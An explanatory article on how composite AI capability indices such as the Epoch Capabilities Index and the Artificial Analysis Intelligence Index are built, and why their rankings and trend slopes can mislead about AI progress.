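# Why composite AI capability indices and benchmark trends can mislead

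## How AI capability is tested, combined and tracked

An AI capability index is a single number that summarises how well an AI model performs on many different tests. Two widely used indices are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Both rank large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many commentators use a plot of the best score over time to judge the pace of AI progress. METR, an evaluation group in Berkeley, publishes another well-known trend line, which tracks the length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans.

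In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174, beating the previous high of 169 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). These scores have no unit. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150, and it warns that a score is meaningless unless compared with those of other models.

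### From one task to a headline

The steps from a test result to a statement about AI progress are easiest to follow for a single model, such as Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026.

Testing starts with a single task, such as a mathematics problem with one correct answer that a program can check. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare models. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics, has four tiers. Fable 5 solved 87% of the problems in tiers 1 to 3 and 88% in tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The higher score on the hardest tier may be due to chance, or models and mathematicians may find different things hard. Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic only the previous November, scored below 10% on tier 4.

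Those percentages apply to models in a particular set-up. Epoch ran every model at maximum reasoning effort on its standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its task and tools. Testers use the term elicitation for the prompts, tools, computing budget and attempts they give a model to bring out its best performance. Elicitation can change scores considerably. In Epoch AI data from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 36% of the OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for an American school mathematics competition, without extended reasoning. It solved 78% when allowed up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) for reasoning. Epoch gave the two set-ups separate capability estimates, 138.1 and 142.5. Generous elicitation can also be slow and expensive. Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to achieve its leading score on the Artificial Analysis index (O’Shei, 2026, *Fable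 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*).

Fable 5's safety filters could flag a question, and the tester then got either a refusal or, with a fallback switched on, an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) used the fallback and recorded that the older model answered about 8% of tasks, mostly scientific ones. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, describes how each tester had to choose between a "pure" evaluation of Fable 5 alone and a "practical" one that included refusals and fallbacks. The same product could therefore earn different scores even before anyone combined them into an index.

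A composite index combines a model's scores on several benchmarks into a single number. Fable 5 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 64.9, and had the highest score on five of its ten tests. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), it scored 161, one point above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI later put the two models at 162.5 and 161.7, with 90% confidence intervals that overlap almost entirely (159.3 to 165.8 and 159.0 to 164.9).

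Epoch fitted a line through the scores of successive record-holding models and found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without a reasoning feature. The difference has to do with training. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next fragment of text in a very large body of writing. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader marks the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that earned high marks more likely. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and they learn much of this behaviour through reinforcement learning. The tasks that are easiest to grade automatically closely resemble benchmark questions.

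At 14 points a year, scores should have risen by about 6 points in the five months between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, but they rose by 11 or 12. Epoch changed its statistical method in between, but that changed the stronger models' scores by only about one point on average, so it probably doesn't explain most of the excess. Bogaart and colleagues still caution that Fable 5.2 is only one data point.

Finally, the results are reported to the public. The news site ProPakistani reported Fable 5's one-point lead as a new high score and included a social-media post about Anthropic "dethroning" its rival. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opened a talk with the ECI chart and introduced it as a graph that "tries to represent all of AI progress". Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* claims that the best score grew almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years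 before that. Mathematics problems with checkable answers measure far less than "all of AI progress", and the chart does not show the choices testers made in producing the scores.

### The life of one benchmark

Before composite indices, people often summed up a language model by its score on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam on subjects from astronomy and genetics to international law. Random guessing earns 25%. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) traced the scores over time in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. When researchers published MMLU in 2020, the best model was GPT-3, at 43.9%, while the older GPT-2 scored 32.4%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023. Scores then rose slowly, to 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, and then AI companies stopped reporting them.

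A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. MMLU has reached this point. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93% unless it has learned the wrong answers in the key. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, a range narrow enough that the differences may be noise.

Epoch's data make it possible to set three of those models side by side on a harder test.

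| Model | MMLU | OTIS Mock AIME | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 86.4% | 1% | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 88.7% | 6% | 128.8 |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 90.2% | 38% | 137.5 |

GPT-4.1 scores 1.5 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on MMLU but solves about six times as many of the competition problems. MMLU probably understated the progress, but the table doesn't quite prove it. Knowing some law and astronomy is a different ability from solving competition mathematics, and GPT-4.1 may simply have improved much more at the mathematics.

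Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people say it measures. MMLU has "language understanding" in its name, but it requires a model to pick one of four answers to an exam question. Whether that amounts to understanding is open to argument and can't be calculated from the scores.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write the relation between score and ability as a formula:

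*s* = *q* + *ξ* + *ε*/*B*

Here *s* is a model's score, *q* its true quality, *ε* random noise, *B* the validity of the benchmark, and *ξ* any systematic gap between score and quality, for instance because test questions leaked into the training data or because a developer trained specifically for the test. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a question separates systems best when its difficulty is close to what those systems can do. As systems improve, the easy questions stop distinguishing between them, *B* falls and the noise term grows. Esposito and Zhang assume this form rather than estimating it from data. It is still useful because it separates random noise from systematic gaps, which need different remedies. Combining many tests reduces noise but does not remove a systematic gap that all the tests share.

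### Why testers combine benchmarks

When a benchmark becomes saturated, researchers usually build a harder one. In early 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of MMLU, and others released Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best model at the time scored 13.4%. By April 2026 the top score was 44.7%. But comparing 44.7% on the new exam with 90.2% on the old one doesn't show how much models have improved, and Lee points out that it is difficult even to say how much harder the new exam is.

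Epoch AI puts the useful life of a benchmark at one to three years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), says that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Models passed the human level on SuperGLUE, a language test from 2019, after eighteen months. Any chart that covers more than a few years therefore has to combine several tests.

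The other difficulty is that many models have not taken the same tests. An early version of the ECI drew on 1,123 results for 147 models and 39 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 5,733 possible results. In the results that Epoch published with it, Llama 2-70B, a 2023 model from Meta, shares no test with GPT-5. Llama 2-70B has a score on GSM8K (school-level word problems) but not on the OTIS Mock AIME or FrontierMath, while GPT-5 has scores on those two but not on GSM8K. They can be compared indirectly through models such as the original GPT-4, which solved 92% of GSM8K and 1% of the OTIS problems. The ECI uses such overlaps to estimate test difficulty and model capability together, whereas Artificial Analysis takes a weighted average over a common set of tests.

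A common set of tests has to change as its tests saturate, so index scores from different dates may not be comparable. On the Artificial Analysis index, Fable 5 scored 64.9 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November. The June score covers ten tests and the November score covers nine, so the similar scores don't show that Anthropic's models failed to improve. Anthropic's best ECI score rose by more than eleven points over the same five months.

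### Who uses the numbers, and Goodhart's law

Esposito and Zhang note that benchmark scores appear in press releases and regulatory filings. Forecasters also extrapolate from benchmark trends. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments set explicit triggers for rethinking policy, tied to observable indicators such as time horizons and results on privately held benchmarks. They also observe that forecasting models increasingly shape investment in AI, so a benchmark trend can influence investors who have never looked at the benchmark. AI laboratories' safety policies tie precautions to capability levels, so applying them requires measuring capability. Anthropic keeps an internal index for its models, the AECI, which applies Epoch's method to a different set of benchmarks.

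All this gives people reasons to want a particular score, usually a high one, though a developer facing a capability limit might prefer a low one. The British economist Charles Goodhart gave the standard warning about such situations in 1975, when he wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". He was describing what happens to relationships between the money supply and the wider economy when the authorities use them to set monetary policy. The popular wording comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

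Goodhart's "tend to" seems to fit AI better than Strathern's sentence. A developer who trains a model to do well on mathematics benchmarks may well make it better at mathematics, but by less than the scores suggest. Epoch AI writes that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, in which case its own index, the ECI, overestimates their models. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) do this more aggressively, which would make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is.

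### Order, speed and usefulness

Critics who call an index misleading may mean that it ranks models in the wrong order, that it misstates the speed of progress, or that its scores do not carry over to real work. Evidence for one of these problems is not necessarily evidence for the others. For example, if every developer began training harder for the tests in the same year, the ranking could stay the same while the trend line steepened without a matching rise in capability.

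Rankings are most problematic when one number stands for several abilities. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reported that Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall ECI, by 166 to 164, but trailed it on the software engineering benchmarks, by 164 to 167. The overall ranking would therefore have misled a company choosing a coding assistant. Better statistics do not remove this problem. Epoch's newer method gives a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1, but this applies to the general scale and does not establish which model writes better software.

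People who accept the same capability scores disagree about why progress sped up. Epoch dates the acceleration in the ECI to April 2024 and notes that it roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running thread begun in 2024), split the trend by company and found that the 2024 acceleration was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show a similar doubling of slope, but only from late 2025. Some observers credit that later change to AI agents helping to build AI, while nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic had simply reached the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning a year or so after OpenAI. The two explanations imply quite different futures, and the data after each change in slope are sparse.

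Timothy Lee describes benchmark tasks as well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, whereas much office work depends on other people and on goals that change along the way. This difference raises doubts about how well benchmarks predict performance on real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tried six leading models on some of its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI. A model can miss that demanding standard and still be very useful. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models helped its engineers through software migrations that were otherwise infeasible, and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

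*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Ramez Naam (2026), compares task lengths that forecasters extrapolated from ECI scores with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, the largest discrepancy anyone has quantified. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation rather than the underlying benchmarks, since converting an ECI score into a task length requires estimation.

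## How an index turns many scores into one number

Artificial Analysis decides for itself how much each test counts in its average, while Epoch AI leaves that to a statistical model.

### A weighted average

Artificial Analysis publishes the weights and grading rules of its Intelligence Index. Version 5.0, from October 2026, has nine tests in four categories, and each category makes up 25% of the total.

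| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long business projects with thousands of files | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Office workflows across simulated apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Tasks based on long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 10% |
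| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific tasks on the command line | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Research problems in physics | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | 10% for accuracy, 5% for not guessing |
| | HLE-Diamond | Very hard exam questions | 10% |

The firm multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. A model that completes 60% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 earns 6 index points from it. Because the weights apply to whole tests, single questions count for very different amounts. Each of the 40 problems in CritPt's hard subset is worth 0.25 points, while one more correct answer on AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 questions, adds about 0.003 points for accuracy.

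AA-Briefcase doesn't produce a percentage score. AI judges compare pairs of submissions and check each one against a list of requirements, and Artificial Analysis turns the results into an Elo rating, the rating system used in chess. To include this rating in the average, the firm subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,000 becomes 25% and 1,500 becomes 50%. A gain of 100 Elo points then adds 0.75 points to the index. The divisor works like a second weight, although it doesn't appear in the table of weights. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double that gain to 1.5 points.

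Scores and rankings also depend on the scoring method. On AutomationBench-AA, Artificial Analysis gives partial credit for each objective a model completes, but a task scores zero if the model breaks one of the task's rules. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% by this method, ahead of Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3. It completed every objective without breaking a rule on only 41.6% of tasks, and by that stricter measure the firm lists Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 behind it, rather than Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3.

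Changing the weights can change the ranking. The next table compares two invented models under two sets of weights that Artificial Analysis used in 2026. Version 4.0 weighted all four categories equally, while version 4.1 gave more weight to agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps using tools.

| | Agents | Coding | Science | General | Index with 4.0 weights | Index with 4.1 weights |
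|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in version 4.0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | | |
| Weight in version 4.1 | 34% | 24% | 24% | 18% | | |
| Model A | 60 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 47.5 | 49.2 |
| Model B | 45 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 48.8 | 47.7 |

Model B leads by about a point with the first set of weights and trails by 1.5 points with the second, although both models' answers stay the same. A company that wants to automate office work has good reason to prefer the 4.1 weights, while someone who wants a reference source might prefer the 4.0 weights. No test result can show which set of weights is right. Artificial Analysis calls its index a more useful comparison than any other existing metric, but acknowledges that it may not apply to every use.

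### New tests, new scores

Artificial Analysis also replaces tests, mostly because the best models have saturated them. In January 2026, version 4.0 removed three tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge and added three harder ones. The best model solved only 11.6% of the problems in CritPt, one of the new tests, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from deeplearning.ai. The Decoder reported that the top index score fell from 73 to 50.

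The same thing happened on a smaller scale in June. lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), a Chinese copy of the leaderboard, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 61 on version 4.0. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1, the same model scored 56. GPT-5.5 fell from 60 to 55, so Opus 4.8 kept its one-point lead. Other models' scores have moved further since.

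| Version | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (from January 2026) | 61 | 64.9 | | |
| 4.1 and 4.1.1 (from June) | 56 | 60 | 63 | |
| 4.3 (September) | | 50 | 51 | 53 |
| 5.0.1 (from November) | | | | 57 |

A new version can also raise scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on version 4.3 and now scores 57, according to Artificial Analysis' page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*. Some changes don't involve new questions. In August the firm replaced the AI models that grade three of the tests and updated a fourth test, which it said raised scores slightly. In September it extended the time limit on a scientific coding test from 60 to 300 seconds because correct but slow programs had been failing.

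A new version of an index can also change the gaps between models, because their scores don't all move by the same amount. On 4 September, around the release of GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis used version 4.2 and put Astra four points ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but still behind Claude Fable 5.1, in an assessment that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog. Five days later, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) used version 4.3 and put Astra six points ahead of Sol and level with Fable 5.1.

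The later figures may well be better. Version 4.2 removed GPQA Diamond, a science test that no longer separated the leading models. Artificial Analysis had been working on the changes for months and had held back updates during major model launches to keep the index stable. Still, the choice of tests made a real difference to how much progress OpenAI appeared to have made. Astra did worse than Sol on GDPval-AA, a test of office tasks from 44 occupations. GDPval-AA counted for 20% of the index in version 4.1 and 10% in versions 4.2 and 4.3, and version 5.0 dropped it.

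With a plain weighted average, anyone can calculate how much each component contributes. Astra led Sol by 6 points on version 4.3. About 2 of those points came from guessing less often when it lacked the relevant fact. The guessing rate was 92% for Sol and 51% for Astra, on a component weighted at 5%. Another 1.9 points came from Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Astra scored 59.1% and Sol 39.9%. These two of the eleven components account for roughly two-thirds of the lead.

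### Estimating capability and difficulty together

Epoch AI's index can compare models that share no tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which rests on one equation:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

- score(m, b) is the score that the equation predicts for AI model m on benchmark b, between 0% and 100%.
- C_m is the capability of the model.
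- D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark, which is the capability at which a model scores 50%.
- α_b is the benchmark's discrimination, or slope. It determines how steeply scores rise around the 50% mark.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Statisticians call an assumed curve of this kind a link function.

The curve is S-shaped because scores should rise steadily with capability but level off near 0% when a test is far too hard and near 100% when it is far too easy.

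On the paper's scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 3. For GPT-5, the slope times the gap between capability and difficulty is 3 × (2.65 − 2.0) = 1.95, which the curve converts to a predicted score of 88%. For GPT-4, it is 3 × (1.60 − 2.0) = −1.2, which gives 23%. With a slope of 6, the predicted scores would be 98% and 8%, so a benchmark with a higher slope separates the two models more widely.

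The calculation also works in reverse, from scores to capability. A new model that scored 70% on the benchmark with slope 3 would have a capability of 2.28, the paper's value for OpenAI's o1. Suppose the same model then scored 50% on a second benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 2.5. That score alone would imply a capability of 2.5. No single value fits both scores exactly, and the best compromise is about 2.42. This is closer to 2.5 because the curve is steepest at 50%, where a small change in capability changes the score most. A benchmark on which a model scores close to 100% has hardly any influence on its estimate. In effect, the scores determine how much weight each benchmark gets, whereas Artificial Analysis sets its weights by hand.

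The equation comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that use test results to estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. Examiners use it to compare students who sat different versions of an exam. Item response theory normally works with right and wrong answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues instead used each AI model's average score on a whole benchmark, because for many benchmarks nobody has published the individual answers.

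The data consisted of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch ran some of the tests itself and collected the other scores from outside sources. The fit estimates 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes from these scores. A program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all to minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The calculation takes a few seconds.

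The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, because they depend only on the differences. So does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving one benchmark, a 2019 language test called WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Their capabilities in the paper are 1.81 and 2.65, so one of the paper's units corresponds to about 24 ECI points. Fixing two values doesn't show whether ten points mean as much at the bottom of the scale as at the top.

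### Where the fit is weak

Epoch chooses benchmarks rather than weights, but the effect is similar. Ho and colleagues give the example of splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering them separately. The benchmark then counts twice, even though the models' answers are the same. An analysis of individual questions would not have this problem.

Including two tests of nearly the same skill has much the same effect as splitting one test in two, even if nobody intends it. Three of the five benchmarks Epoch ran itself for the paper were mathematics tests, and Ho and colleagues think their whole collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch also leaves out tests with Elo ratings because the equation needs scores between 0 and 1. AA-Briefcase, one of the heaviest components of the Artificial Analysis index, would therefore not qualify in its usual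 form.

In the early version of the ECI, only about a fifth of the possible scores existed, or seven per model on average. Epoch AI scores a model only if it has at least four results, and with only four, one unusual result can noticeably shift the estimate. Developers also choose which results to report, and Epoch tries to limit the resulting bias by using its own tests and independent leaderboards. Because Epoch fits all the data together, new results can slightly change the scores of old models that nobody has retested. The missing scores may affect the results less than one would expect, since Ho and colleagues got very similar results when they changed the minimum number of benchmarks per model.

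It is also hard to estimate the difficulty of a new benchmark when every model scores close to zero. Those scores all lie on the flat bottom of the S-curve, so they give little information about where the steep part begins. Suppose GPT-5 scores 2% on a new test. If the slope is 3, the difficulty must be about 3.95, but if the slope is 6, it is about 3.30. The gap of 0.65 units is more than a year of progress, since the best models in the paper improved by 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues think that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. A forecaster who used those estimates to predict when models will master a new test would probably name too late a date.

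### Is one number enough?

The equation gives each model a single capability value, as if skill in mathematics and skill in programming were the same thing. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but assume it for simplicity. The usefulness of the index depends on how much this assumption distorts the results.

Reducing many scores to one number distorts comparisons between AI models less than one might expect. Ho and colleagues measured how closely their fitted values matched the actual scores using R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a prediction no better than the average. The mean R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Because the fit used these same scores, the results show that one number describes the data well, which is easier than predicting new results.

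A better check compares the index with something outside it. Ho and colleagues used METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete. They fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models, tested it on the rest, and report an R² of 0.85. The same test on 18 single benchmarks gave a median of 0.62. Six of the 18 had a higher R² than the index, but each of those six had data for at most 13 models. Newer models do better on nearly everything, which probably inflates the figures for the index and the single benchmarks alike, but most of the single benchmarks still predicted time horizons less well than the index did.

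Combining tests also reduces random error, as long as the tests' errors are independent. For example, if nine equally weighted tests are each off by about 3 points, their average is typically off by only about 1 point. A badly worded question or an unlucky run on one test then matters much less.

The remaining errors in the ECI are partly systematic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Greg Burnham found the same pattern in 2025 using principal components analysis, which finds the few dimensions that best account for the variation in a dataset. Ho and colleagues report that two components explained most of the variation in scores. The first was roughly general capability. The second, which Burnham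 called "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside its general one. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well at mathematics as Epoch would expect from a model with a general score of 160. Epoch warns that highly specialised models may get a low general score despite being very capable in their own field.

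A single number works much less well when people and AI models are placed on the same scale. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI but do little better than chance on GPQA's graduate-level science questions. Many AI models show the opposite pattern, and no single ordering of ability and difficulty can produce both.

A 2026 extension of the ECI therefore estimates four abilities for each test-taker, including human groups that range from average people to committees of experts. Each benchmark draws on the four abilities in different proportions, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The abilities that emerged correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long tasks with tools, and older question-answering tests. The four-ability model predicted held-out scores far better than a one-ability model.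 The best AI models ranked above every human group on the science tests but below human experts on the puzzles.

Those results are strong evidence against putting people and AI models on one scale, but weaker evidence that there are exactly four abilities. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and repeated runs of the calculation agreed on what the abilities were only after the researchers assumed that experts do at least as well as generalists on every ability and that new releases in a model family tend to improve. Even with those assumptions, six of ten runs put the best models above the average person on the puzzles, and four put them below. Estimates of current models' ability on older question-answering tests are even less certain, because none of these models has taken the tests that mainly define that ability.

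Buyers may care about differences that hardly affect an index. On version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53, but the average task cost $3.26 with Astra and $7.63 with Fable 5.1.

Guessing is a more serious example. AA-Omniscience lets a model decline to answer. Of the questions a model did not answer correctly, its "hallucination rate" is the share that it answered wrongly instead of declining. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on the overall index, although the model's hallucination rate at maximum effort was 59%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, Artificial Analysis's October article on Argon's successor.

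Avoiding guesses has a weight of 5%, so this difference of 55 percentage points is worth only 2.75 points on the index. A model can make up for it by completing a few more coding tasks. Suppose both models knew the answers to half of the 3,000 questions. GPT-6.2 Astra would then give 885 wrong answers and Gemini 4 Argon would give 60. Artificial Analysis also publishes a separate score for this test. That score penalises wrong answers and runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets 0. Astra would get about 20 and Argon 48. Someone who needs a model to look up facts would learn far more from that score than from the overall ranking.

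## Why the slope of an index is not the speed of progress

An index can rank models correctly and still give a wrong picture of how fast they are improving. Claims about speed matter outside research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy that depends partly on whether capabilities are improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. Applying this threshold requires comparing the sizes of improvements, which a ranking doesn't show.

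### Order, distance and ratio

An ordinal scale gives only an order. The runner who places second in a race, for example, may finish a tenth of a second or a whole minute behind the winner. On an interval scale, equal steps in the number mean equal steps in the thing measured, but the zero point is arbitrary. In degrees Celsius, for instance, the rise from 10 to 20 is as large as the rise from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale also has a true zero. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, 10 and 20 degrees Celsius become 283 and 293, so the second temperature is about 3.5% higher.

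Saying that model B is better than model A requires only a ranking. Saying that progress was faster in one period than in another, or twice as fast, requires an interval scale because it compares gains. Changing the unit or zero point of such a scale leaves the ratio between two gains the same. Saying that one model is twice as capable as another requires a ratio scale, and the ECI is not one. GPT-5 scores 150 on the ECI and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, which would make GPT-5 15% more capable. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, the same models score 2.65 and 1.81, which would make GPT-5 46% more capable. The two scales differ only in their unit and zero point, so neither percentage measures how much more capable GPT-5 is.

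Epoch AI treats the ECI as an interval scale. It calls the scale linear and writes that, in theory, a 10-point jump should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. It interprets a change in slope as faster or slower progress, but says the slope has no absolute meaning. It also warns that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the ECI. Whether the steps are equal depends on the curve used to convert scores into capability.

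### The same scores at three speeds

Suppose a developer releases one model a year, and four successive models score 50%, 73.1%, 88.1% and 95.3% on a benchmark. The gains shrink from 23.1 to 15.0 to 7.2 percentage points, but no score can exceed 100%, so smaller gains near the top don't show that progress is slowing. A link function, the assumed curve between capability and expected score, is meant to correct for this. The next table applies three link functions to the same four scores.

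| Link function | Expected score at capability *x* | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Progress looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | steady |
| Complementary log-log | 1 − e^(−e^*x*) | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.36 | slower each year |
| Log-log | e^(−e^(−*x*)) | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.96 | faster each year |

Each step is the difference in capability between two scores on the curve. On the complementary log-log curve, a score of 50% corresponds to a capability of −0.37 and 73.1% to 0.27, so the step is 0.64. The rows have different units, so steps can be compared only within a row.

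All three curves are S-shaped, but only the logistic is symmetric. The complementary log-log curve rises slowly from 0% and reaches 100% abruptly, so the last few percentage points take little extra capability. The log-log curve rises abruptly from 0% and approaches 100% slowly.

Both lopsided curves suit plausible kinds of task. The complementary log-log curve describes the chance of solving a problem that needs only one good idea, if good ideas come independently and each step up in capability multiplies their expected number by a constant factor. The log-log curve describes the chance of completing a task that a single mistake would ruin, if mistakes are independent and each step up in capability divides their expected number by a constant factor. The four scores aren't enough to tell which description is right.

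### What many benchmarks can settle

Fitting many benchmarks together does narrow the choice of scale. The ECI uses one curve for all benchmarks, which the fit can shift or stretch for each benchmark but can't otherwise reshape. Two benchmarks taken by the same models must therefore give the same relative sizes for the gaps between those models.

Suppose the first three models above also take a harder test and score 11.9%, 26.9% and 50%. With the logistic curve, the two steps between successive models are equal on each test. With the complementary log-log curve, the second step is 75% as large as the first on the original test but 88% as large on the harder one, so this curve can't fit both tests exactly.

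The conflict is small, though. A complementary log-log curve that matches the original test scores and the first and last scores on the harder test predicts a middle score of 28.4% on the harder test, instead of 26.9%. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, predicted scores typically differed from actual scores by about 10 percentage points. Averaging over more than a thousand scores reduces this noise, but a difference of 1.5 points is still hard to detect.

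Ho and colleagues tried one alternative to the logistic curve, a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and concluded that the two performed about equally well. The straight line had a slightly higher R² (0.868 against 0.864), but a second statistical criterion favoured the logistic curve. Yet the four scores in the example, which show steady progress under the logistic curve, would show slowing progress under the straight line.

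With enough data, it can be possible to test which curve fits best. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, gives the example of chess ratings, which originally used a curve based on the normal distribution. Chess organisers switched to the logistic curve because weaker players won more often than the old curve predicted. Rare upsets like these show which curve fits better, but AI benchmark scores near 0% and 100% are too noisy to show this.

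Lewis raises a more fundamental doubt about using one curve shape for every benchmark. On the logistic curve, a rise from 50% to 73% always represents the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. There is no obvious reason why this should hold for both short maths problems and long programming tasks. Without this assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models, and any rescaling that preserves that order fits equally well.

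The ECI's published margins of error don't cover this problem. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a method that gives a range of plausible values for each model. According to Epoch AI's description, it still applies the logistic curve to every benchmark, so the ranges reflect noisy and missing scores but not uncertainty about the curve.

### The bend of 2024

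The best-known claim that progress changed speed concerns 2024. Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the capabilities of record-holding models and estimated from the data that the bend came in April 2024. Before then, capability rose by 0.352 units a year (roughly 8 ECI points), and afterwards by 0.689 (roughly 16). The second slope is 1.95 times the first, just below the factor of 2 they had set as the threshold for detecting an acceleration.

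They also tested the method on simulated data. When the speed of progress doubled for all models, with moderate noise, the method detected the acceleration within two to three months. But when progress was steady, it falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. They recommend the method for flagging possible accelerations for further study.

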